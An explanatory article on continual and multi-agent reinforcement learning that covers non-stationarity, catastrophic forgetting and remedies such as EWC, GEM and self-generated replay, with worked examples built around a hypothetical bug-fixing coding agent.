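# Continual learning and multi-agent learning: two open problems for reinforcement learning agents

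## What it means for an agent to keep learning, alone or among others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Continual learning means learning from a stream of changing tasks or data while keeping useful earlier abilities. In multi-agent learning, several agents share an environment, where each agent's results depend partly on what the others do, and the others may be learning too.

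Most AI agents in use today neither keep learning nor learn among other agents. Their developers train them first, mostly alone, and then deploy them with fixed weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and find it in the field's best-known successes. The backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo, and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, had all stopped learning by the time they competed.

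As a running example, suppose a software company deploys a language-model agent to fix bugs. It works with a reviewing agent that accepts or rejects its patches, a testing agent and a few human engineers. The code, the company's rules and the other agents will all change after deployment.

### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as an error message, and takes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The environment then returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, such as 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action.

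Training adjusts the weights so that the expected total reward goes up. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard policy-gradient formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t<H} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $J$ for the expected total reward. A trajectory $\tau$ is a complete run of $H$ steps, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action taken there. $G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable, and $G_t$ sets how far to move them. If the coding agent happens to read the failing test before it edits anything, and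 the run ends well, it becomes more likely to read the test first next time. Every other action in that run also becomes more likely, whether or not it helped, and only averaging over many runs separates the useful actions from the useless ones.

Developers train language-model agents in much the same way, treating each piece of generated text as an action. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times and a checker scores each attempt. The update then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Because GRPO compares attempts with this average, it doesn't need a second network to predict how well an attempt should score.

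Reinforcement learning usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers. The company might take 500 old bug reports with the patches its engineers wrote and train the model to assign a higher probability to those patches, word by word. During SFT, the model doesn't generate its own answers or receive a reward.

Either kind of training moves the policy away from where it began, and KL divergence measures how far. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

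$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the coding agent used to start half its jobs by reading the tests and half by editing straight away, and after training it reads the tests first in 90% of jobs. The divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the policies were identical. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so the direction of the comparison matters. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep a model close to its starting point.

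Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change differently. It keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the two thin matrices together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The company could train such an add-on for its own code and remove it later to recover the original model exactly.

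### The assumption of a fixed source

The policy-gradient formula is an average over the trajectories that the current policy produces in the environment. An average over last month's trajectories is a good guide to next month's only if the environment keeps producing the same kind. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary supervised training rests on the same assumption, since gradient descent treats its examples as independent draws from one fixed distribution.

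They locate the trouble in the objective. Most reinforcement learning optimizes reward within an episode, a bounded stretch of $H$ steps such as one game or one bug. What a long-lived agent should care about is reward over its whole future, and the two differ by everything that happens after the episode ends:

$$J_{\text{future}}(\pi) - J_{\text{episode}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^H R_{t+H} + \gamma^{H+1} R_{t+H+1} + \dots\big]$$

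where $R_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. As long as every episode comes from the same distribution, leaving out those later rewards does no harm, because future episodes will look like this one. Once the distribution drifts, the training favours whatever the agent is doing now. The example in Khetarpal and colleagues is a taxi agent whose traffic differs between the morning rush, lunchtime and the evening. If it takes many learning steps during the morning rush with no regard for the rest of the day, it gets worse at the rest of the day. The coding agent would be in the same position after three months of nothing but Python work, on the morning an old Java service breaks. A large loss of this kind goes by the name of catastrophic forgetting.

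In principle, the remedy is to weight past and present experience by how well each represents the future, but the agent can only guess at these weights because the future is unknown.

Other learning agents break the assumption even if the tasks stay the same. From the point of view of agent $i$, the average reward for an action $a^i$ in state $s$ already includes the behaviour of everyone else, whose joint actions are $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$:

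$$r(s, a^i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}} \pi(\mathbf{a}^{-i} \mid s)\, r(s, a^i, \mathbf{a}^{-i})$$

If the other agents keep their policies fixed, they are effectively part of the environment, and the agent has an ordinary single-agent problem. If their policies change, the outcomes of the agent's actions change too. Suppose a large patch earns a coding agent 1 when a reviewing agent accepts it and 0 otherwise, while a small patch is always accepted and earns 0.6. In March the reviewing agent accepts 80% of large patches, so a large patch is worth 0.8 on average, and the coding agent learns to write large ones. In April the vendor retrains the reviewing agent, which now accepts only 30%. Large patches are now worth 0.3 on average, half the value of small ones, although the code base and the reward rule have not changed. If the reviewing agent is also learning from the patches it sees, each agent's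 adaptation changes the other's data, and this process is not guaranteed to settle.

### Kinds of change

Non-stationarity is the general name for a data source that changes over time. Khetarpal and colleagues sort it by scope and by driver. Scope means which parts of the problem change: the states, the available actions, the rewards, the transitions (what follows from an action), or the observations and how they arise from the underlying state. Driver means what causes the change. It is passive if it runs independently of the agent's actions, active if it depends on them, and hybrid if both are at work. For the coding agent:

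| Change | Scope | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| The company switches to a new test framework | Transitions | Passive |
| Managers begin to value security over speed | Rewards | Passive |
| The company withdraws permission to deploy code | Actions | Passive |
| The reviewing agent learns from the coding agent's patches | Transitions, rewards | Active |
| A vendor also retrains that reviewing agent every month | Transitions, rewards | Hybrid |

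An agent cannot learn from an environment that changes arbitrarily, because it gives no consistent signal. Researchers therefore usually assume either that the speed of change is limited or that the environment stays stable for long stretches between abrupt changes.

The same problem can also be described with fixed rules, if the state of the world includes time or the hidden weights of the reviewing agent. The coding agent then sees only part of that state. This equivalence is exact for changes in rewards and transitions. It suggests a different strategy, in which the agent infers the hidden variable, such as whether the reviewer has become stricter, instead of relearning its policy each time.

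Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after deployment. The agent's own effect on its surroundings, outside changes, and new goals fit the table easily. The fourth, which they call emergent novelty, covers situations that were always possible but never came up in training. For example, the coding agent's policy may fail on a payroll script that nobody has touched in twenty years, even though the environment has not changed.

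### What can change inside the agent

An agent has more than one place to keep what it learns. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents from a group that signs itself the CLE Team, puts the options into one update rule:

$$(\theta, s) \rightarrow U(\theta, s, e)$$

In this rule $s$ is the agent's persistent state, no longer the state of the world. It includes everything the agent keeps between tasks outside its weights $\theta$, such as notes, stored cases, and files describing skills. The harness, the software around the model that runs its actions, manages this state and feeds the relevant parts back to the model. The experience $e$ consists of records of past work and any feedback or reward, and $U$ is whatever procedure turns that experience into a change.

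Suppose the coding agent's patch fails because the company's build tool needs an undocumented flag. The agent can write the flag into a notes file, which changes $s$ but not $\theta$. The company can run a training update that makes the model use the flag unprompted, which changes $\theta$. The two methods can be combined. With frozen weights, the rule reduces to $U(\theta, s, e) = (\theta, s')$, so everything the agent learns has to fit into the new persistent state $s'$ and be supplied to the model at the right moment.

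Changing $\theta$ during use is rarer. One example is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. The policy-gradient formula requires data from the current policy, so each update makes the older data stale. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor completes a cycle of deployment and data collection in 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the system showed 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, but these figures don't separate the effect of frequent updates from the effect of using reinforcement learning at all.

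### When the best agent never stops learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define a problem as one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning.

To make this exact, they start from the agent's history, the full sequence of its actions and observations. The designer picks a basis $\Lambda_B$, a set of candidate policies, for example every possible setting of the weights of one network. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new piece of history. Learning is therefore a search through the basis. An agent has stopped learning if, after some history, it behaves forever like one fixed member. Write $\Lambda$ for all the agents the designer could build, and $v$ for how well an agent performs in the given environment. The problem counts as continual reinforcement learning when

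$$\text{every } \lambda^* \in \Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda) \text{ never settles on a member of } \Lambda_B$$

It follows that no member of the basis is optimal. If one were, an agent could find it and stop.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world that has ten hidden variants and a 0.001 chance of switching between them at every step. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. One kept adjusting its estimates with a constant step size of 0.1, while the other gradually reduced its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size earned a higher average reward. The researchers call this conclusion unsurprising, since they built the environment so that any fixed policy must fail.

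*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) presents a less contrived case, a research environment based on the online game Agar.io. The agent steers a cell that grows by absorbing others. As the cell grows, it slows down and its field of view widens, so the agent's success changes the problem it faces. Policies frozen after 32 million and 48 million training steps collapsed over time in the harder settings but not in the easier ones. Three methods designed for continual learning also failed to play the full game well, so the results are stronger evidence against freezing policies than for any existing alternative.

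Except in a special case, choosing a different basis turns a continual problem into an ordinary one, an odd feature of the definition that Abel and colleagues acknowledge. Take the coding agent with frozen weights and a growing notes file. If the basis is the network under every setting of its weights, without notes, the agent never settles on any member, because its notes keep changing what it does. If one member is instead the network together with its note-taking procedure, the agent has settled on that member from its first day. Abel and colleagues argue that hardware and the choice of network fix a natural basis in practice. That seems fair for a network on its own but less clear for a model inside a harness.

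### The case for treating this as a frontier

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that agents will come to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, and that this data will dwarf what humans have written. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", the claim that methods that learn with massive computation eventually beat those built on human insight. One of the essay's examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and then generated around a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof is a good example of experience outgrowing human data, but a weaker example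 of learning that never ends, because the rules of formal proof are essentially fixed.

The argument that an agent should never stop learning comes from the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton set out in 2024. It holds that the world is always larger than the agent, so no agent has the capacity to represent the right action for every situation it could meet. An agent therefore makes the best use of its limited capacity by learning the part of the world it is in and adapting as it moves on. This applies even when the environment doesn't change. Behdin and colleagues cite earlier work by Sutton in which an agent that kept adapting outperformed one that converged on a fixed solution, in a stationary environment where observations revealed only part of the state.

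Behdin and colleagues name one exception to the hypothesis, a checkers engine that has provably solved the game and so gains nothing from further learning. They therefore limit their own thesis to deployments where the best policy is out of reach and the agent keeps receiving a trustworthy reward. They also concede that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, and object mainly that humans, rather than the agent, decide when it happens. For the coding agent, a trustworthy reward may be the harder condition to meet. Tests pass or fail within minutes, but a bad design decision can take a year to show, and the reviewing agent may accept a patch only because its standards are lenient. Researchers also disagree about how much the lack of continual learning limits today's agents.

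Other agents strengthen the argument from size, since no agent can completely model a world that contains several others as complex as itself. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that most of the change people experience comes from living among a great many agents whose behaviour changes for reasons that may be unknown. According to rustj's online essay *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated his case for learning from experience in a WIRED interview in April 2026. In the essay's subtitle, rustj names "other minds" as a difficulty for the whole programme.

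## How training on a new task overwrites an old one

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. Training on a new task adjusts those weights to reduce error on that task, without accounting for error on the old one. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They trained a small network on single-digit sums that involve a 1, then on sums that involve a 2, and the network quickly lost the ability to answer the first set.

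### Two tasks and two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It takes two numbers and outputs

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Task A has a single example: for the input (1, 1) the output should be 2. Training from zero raises both weights equally and stops at $w = (1, 1)$, which solves the task. Task B also has a single example: for the input (1, 0) the output should be 0, but the model currently gives 1. With the usual loss, half the squared error, a training step changes the weights by

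$$\Delta \mathbf{w} = -\eta\,(y - \text{target})\,\mathbf{x}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. B's second input is 0, so training on B leaves $w_2$ alone and lowers $w_1$ to 0. The model ends at (0, 1). It now solves B, but its output on A has fallen from 2 to 1.

The model could have solved both tasks, because the weights (0, 2) solve A and B exactly. Training on B never reaches those weights, since raising $w_2$ does not reduce B's error.

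How far a step on B disturbs A depends on how much their inputs overlap:

$$\Delta y_A = -\eta\,(y_B - \text{target}_B)\,(\mathbf{x}_A \cdot \mathbf{x}_B)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_A \cdot \mathbf{x}_B$ is 1, so training on B lowers A's output by as much as it lowers B's. If B's input had been (1, −1), the product would have been 0 and training on B could not have affected A. Overlap can also help. If B's target had been 1, the model would already have solved B after learning A. The same reasoning holds for small steps in a deep network, with the gradients of the two outputs in place of the two inputs. A coding agent's Python and Java skills presumably overlap a great deal, so knowing Python makes Java easier to learn, but training on Java can also more easily damage the agent's Python skills.

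### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Suppose the model starts at (1, 1) and trains on A and B together with a learning rate of 0.5. In the first step A is already correct, so only B changes the weights. It lowers $w_1$ to 0.5, which reduces A's output to 1.5. In the second step A's example pushes both weights up and B's pushes $w_1$ down, which moves the model to (0.5, 1.25). Further steps take it to (0, 2).

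Replaying old data requires storing it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, object that the amount of data to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add that keeping old examples can raise privacy concerns in fields such as healthcare. A software company might face the same problem if its agent had learned from a former client's code.

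Stored examples can also be used to check each update. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test whether a proposed update would raise the loss on any old task's stored examples. If it would, their method, GEM, substitutes the nearest update that would not. On the two-weight model with a learning rate of 0.01, the first step takes A's output to 1.99. After that, GEM lowers $w_1$ and raises $w_2$ by equal amounts, and the model ends at (0, 1.99). GEM computes a gradient for every past task at every step, which takes a lot of computation when there are many tasks.

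### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, does without the old examples. It adds a penalty for moving each weight away from its value after task A:

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after training on A, $F_i$ is the weight's importance to A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

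The importances come from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to small changes in the weights. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the full matrix as

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x, \theta)^\top\big]$$

We can apply this to the two-weight model by treating its output as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1. For task A, $F$ is then a two-by-two matrix of 1s. The average must be taken over outputs drawn from this curve. At (1, 1) the model fits A's target perfectly, so the gradient at that target is 0. An importance computed from that gradient would also be 0, and neither weight would be protected.

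EWC keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, so both weights get importance 1. With strength 1, training on B minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 1)^2$$

and stops at (0.5, 1). The model outputs 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B, so it is wrong by 0.5 on both. A different strength only divides the error differently. The weights settle at $w_1 = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and $w_2 = 1$, and the two errors always add up to 1. At strength 9, for instance, the error is 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B.

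The diagonal leaves out how the weights work together. The off-diagonal 1s represent the fact that a rise in $w_2$ can make up for a fall in $w_1$. With the full matrix, the penalty becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, which is exactly A's own loss, and training on B reaches (0, 2) without a stored example. The penalty matches A's loss exactly only because the model is linear. The full matrix is also far too big for real networks. *Continual Learning* (2020) notes that its number of entries is the square of the number of weights, while the diagonal has one entry per weight. One image classifier in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments had 1,109,240 weights, so its full matrix would have about 1.2 trillion entries.

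A large network has many ways to solve a task, so a good solution to B may lie close to the old solution to A, in which case EWC's diagonal approximation may be good enough. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on recognising handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. It learned many such tasks in sequence, and its errors grew only modestly. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved the first task better than no penalty did, but left too little freedom to learn the second.

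They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari video games, moving from one game to another and sometimes back. The score counted 1 for each game played at human level or better, for a maximum of 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, but with it the agents learned to play several games. A separate short-term replay buffer for each inferred game and a few game-specific weights also helped. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and Ferenc Huszár questioned in 2018 whether the penalty is suitable for more.

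### Giving each task its own weights

Interference disappears if each task has its own weights. In the example, A keeps (1, 1) and B gets a second pair, which solves B at its starting value of (0, 0). The model now stores four numbers instead of two, and a hundred tasks would need two hundred. It also needs a way to identify the current task. Because the tasks share no weights, training on one cannot improve performance on the other.

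*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes less extreme versions that reserve part of a network for each task or add new modules as tasks arrive. The LoRA add-ons from the previous section can work this way. Each is about 0.4% the size of a large weight matrix, so a hundred would take up about 40% as much space as the matrix. They would all use the original model, but the Python add-on would not benefit from anything the Java add-on learned.

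### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the standard measures. After each task they test the learner on all $T$ tasks, and write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $b_j$ for the accuracy on task $j$ before any training, the measures are

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} (R_{T,i} - R_{i,i})$$

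$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} (R_{i-1,i} - b_i)$$

Suppose the company trains its coding agent on Python, then Java, then database queries, and records the percentage of bugs it fixes:

| After training on | Python | Java | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Python | 80 | 30 | 25 |
| Java | 60 | 70 | 35 |
| Databases | 50 | 55 | 75 |

The average score at the end is 60. Backward transfer compares each skill's score in the last row with its score just after the agent learned it. Python's score fell by 30 points and Java's by 15, so backward transfer averages −22.5, a clear case of catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer is +20 because the Java and database scores had each risen by 20 points before the agent trained on those skills.

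Forward transfer has a second common definition. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the score just after learning a task with that of a separate model trained on that task alone. If such models fixed 65% of Java bugs and 72% of database bugs, the same coding agent's forward transfer would be only +4. On a series of image tasks, EWC scored 0.17 points by this definition, with an uncertainty of 0.9, so earlier tasks showed no sign of helping with later ones. The paper's own method, which also remembers selected past examples, scored 6.1.

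Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared several remedies on 20 digit-recognition tasks, each with its own rotation of the images and only 1,000 training examples. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then backward transfer:

| Method | One pass through each task | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no protection | 0.53, −0.08 | 0.43, −0.40 |
| EWC | 0.55, −0.19 | 0.61, −0.11 |
| A separate network per task | 0.56, 0.00 | 0.67, 0.00 |
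| GEM | 0.86, +0.05 | 0.89, −0.02 |
| One network, all tasks shuffled together | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The separate networks forgot nothing but still finished far behind GEM. Each was small and learned only from its own 1,000 examples, so it could not use what a rotated 7 has in common with an upright one. More training on each task made the unprotected network worse overall, because it had longer to overwrite the earlier tasks. EWC did much worse here than its original results would suggest. The tasks were shorter and had less data than in those original tests, so the comparison mostly shows that EWC's success depends on the setting.

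### Why never forgetting is so demanding

EWC stores one solution to task A and roughly how far the weights can safely move from it. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) describes a learner that stores every solution, so after task A it has the whole line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. It then searches that line for the points that are best on task B and finds (0, 2). The paper says such a learner cannot currently be built, because finding all the best settings of a real network is very hard even for one task.

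Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what any learner must do to never forget a task. They first set a criterion for acceptable performance, such as an error of at most 0.1. Each task then has a set of weights that meet the criterion. For task A this set is a strip around the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, and for task B it is a strip around $w_1 = 0$. After each task, an optimal learner's weights must lie in the overlap of all the sets so far.

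Their first result concerns computing time. To find a point in the overlap, the learner must in effect determine whether the sets overlap at all. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this is NP-hard for sufficiently complicated sets, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One of their examples, a linear model that must keep every error below a fixed bound, is doubtful. Each bound is a pair of linear inequalities, so if the learner has stored them all, linear programming can find a common solution in polynomial time. The argument is more plausible for neural networks, whose solution sets have more complicated shapes. Even there, it describes the worst case, and good approximate methods may exist for the tasks agents actually meet.

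The second result, about memory, is more useful in practice. If the possible tasks are varied enough, an optimal learner must have perfect memory. This means it must be able to recover at least one example from every group of equally good solutions that past tasks have not ruled out, which doesn't require storing all its past data. After A, the next task might require any point on the line, such as (0, 2) or (3, −1), so a learner that kept only (1, 1) would have discarded information it may need. One equation describes the whole line in the two-weight model, but nobody knows a comparably short description for a large network.

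Knoblauch and colleagues use this to explain why replay tends to beat penalties on weight changes. Stored examples approximately preserve the shape of the old solution set, whereas a penalty assumes a shape in advance. For example, diagonal EWC with equal importances represents A's good solutions as a disc around (1, 1), although they form a line.

### When the policy chooses its own data

So far, someone other than the agent has decided when task A ends and task B begins. In reinforcement learning, the agent can cause the switch itself, because its policy determines which situations it sees. Zuffer and colleagues argue more broadly that the standard reinforcement learning problem already involves continual learning, since the rewards, the states and the policy can all change over time.

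Suppose the coding agent breaks the build in 40 of its first 100 jobs and gets plenty of practice at repairing it. As it improves, it breaks the build in only 1 job out of 100. Training on the other 99 keeps changing the shared weights, so when the agent next breaks a build, it may no longer know how to repair it, even though the company's code and the jobs haven't changed. Similarly, agents in competitive games can forget how to play against opponents they no longer meet, which is one reason developers keep training agents against past opponents.

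An agent can also lose the training signal that maintains a skill by succeeding at every attempt. In GRPO, if every attempt at a task succeeds, none scores above the group's average and the update is zero, just as A's example contributed nothing at (1, 1). If the skill later declines, the task produces a signal again once some attempts fail, but this can't restore the skill if the agent no longer attempts the task.

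*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports forgetting within single training runs of language-model agents. The agents solved mathematics problems, played Twenty Questions and handled customer-service requests. Depending on its prompt, a single model chose an action, predicted in words what would follow, criticised the action or proposed a better one. Training then made the better action more likely. This worked well for a while. In the retail customer-service test, a model with 32 billion weights scored 0.56, against 0.49 with GRPO.

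With longer training, every run suffered catastrophic forgetting, and the score fell to 0. Hong and colleagues trace this to roles, such as proposing a better action, that the model had performed only by following instructions. Training never targeted these roles directly, and the model became steadily worse at following the instructions for them. Since the outputs from these roles supplied the targets for further training, worse outputs probably led to further decline. Some runs also replayed stored samples from the same tasks, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the forgetting, perhaps because the samples did not exercise the skill the model was losing.

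The researchers reported results from before the collapse. They also tried penalising the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one in two of the roles. This prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training added little to the final score, so they left the penalty out of their standard method. They updated the policy by imitating improved actions instead of following the policy gradient, so the collapse doesn't show that learning from reward is especially prone to forgetting.

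### Replay without stored data

Training a model to stay close to its old answers is a form of replay, but it requires suitable inputs. The two-weight model at (1, 1) can supply the target 2 for the input (1, 1), but the input has to come from elsewhere. A badly chosen input would do harm. For example, the old model's answer to (1, 0) is 1, and rehearsing that answer would work directly against task B. A language model, however, can generate both the input and the answer as text.

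Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use this to rehearse without stored data. They freeze a copy of the model before the new training, sample texts from it, and add a penalty if the model in training assigns those texts different probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the frozen copy and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. In a small test, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort them and do a variant of addition, one task after another. It lost each earlier skill completely with ordinary training but kept them all with self-generated replay. In a more realistic test, a model with 205 million weights trained first on general web text and then on mathematics. Self-generated samples protected its general ability about as well as the original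 data did. LoRA learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more, even though it changes fewer weights.

Replay works only if the model has room for both the old task and the new one. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, a model of the same size could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. This matters for deployed agents because developers often train small models on a lot of text to make them cheap to run. Some have seen as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

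Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, but halving the step size roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same level in Spanish, and below a certain point smaller steps brought no further benefit. With replay, the model could learn quickly using large steps without the forgetting they otherwise cause.

The test closest to practice used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They collected replay data by giving the model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced openings of scientific papers, stories and programs. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the KL penalty prevented almost all of that loss. With the KL penalty, texts from another model's training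 data worked equally well as replay data. When they instead trained the model to predict those texts word by word, it forgot more than with no replay, possibly because it was learning a second unfamiliar set of data.

These results are strong but cover a narrow range of cases. Most of the models had at most 46 million weights and learned only one new task. A long series of tasks could also cause loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn anything new. Free samples may miss rare skills. If the coding agent's knowledge of the payroll script appears in one text out of a million, ten thousand samples will probably not include it. Free samples could also miss the instruction-following that failed in Hong and colleagues' runs, where the researchers penalised drift directly in the affected roles.

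Work on larger models also supports replay. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe that mixes a small share of old data into the new text when a developer continues a model's original training. The recipe kept losses nearly negligible in models of 405 million and 10 billion weights. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) schedule replay by how far the weights have moved instead of by the number of training steps, and report consistently less forgetting in models of up to 13 billion weights.

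The effect of size itself is less clear. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less, but Hou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. The two findings may be compatible, because Marek and colleagues compared models that were equally good before fine-tuning, whereas a larger model in ordinary use usually starts out better and so has more to lose.

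Some measured forgetting is also recoverable. Zheng and others, cited by Hou and colleagues, call this "spurious forgetting". The model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevented this forgetting. If the coding agent's Java score falls because it starts returning patches in the wrong format, a little further training may restore the score, and the company would not need to teach the agent Java again.

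## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

The company can teach its coding agent a new skill by imitation, using SFT on good patches, or by reinforcement learning, rewarding each of the agent's own patches that passes the tests. In 2025 three research groups reported that reinforcement learning does much less damage to a model's older skills than SFT does. In later experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning also forgot less than those trained with SFT, but in some cases they still forgot a great deal.

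### The trade-off between learning and forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, a stronger model wrote the worked answers, and the researchers kept only those with a correct result. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on six unrelated tests, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

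A method can always forget less by learning less, so comparing one run of each would prove little. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes. For each method, they plotted the best old-task score reached at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, old-task scores stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop in old-task scores. A robot-control model with 7 billion weights showed the same difference when it learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers. On the chemistry task, SFT produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, although the larger ones started from higher scores.

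### A quantity that predicts forgetting

To find out what drives the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough to train on hundreds of times. They started with a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. For the digits, any answer of the right parity was correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes. SFT needs specific labels, so the researchers picked them arbitrarily, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity.

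Forgetting turned out to follow the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Runs from both training methods fell on the same curve, as did SFT runs with different arbitrary labels. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58% of the variation, even when the researchers weighted it by the Fisher importances that EWC uses. The fit was looser for the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$), which the researchers attribute to noise in estimating the divergence and the accuracy.

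The best evidence that divergence from the original model matters more than the training method comes from an experiment in which SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning. For the digit task, the researchers could calculate the labels that give perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and they used those labels for SFT. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. Imitation is therefore not harmful in itself, but the answers people usually collect for it may be far from anything the model would have written.

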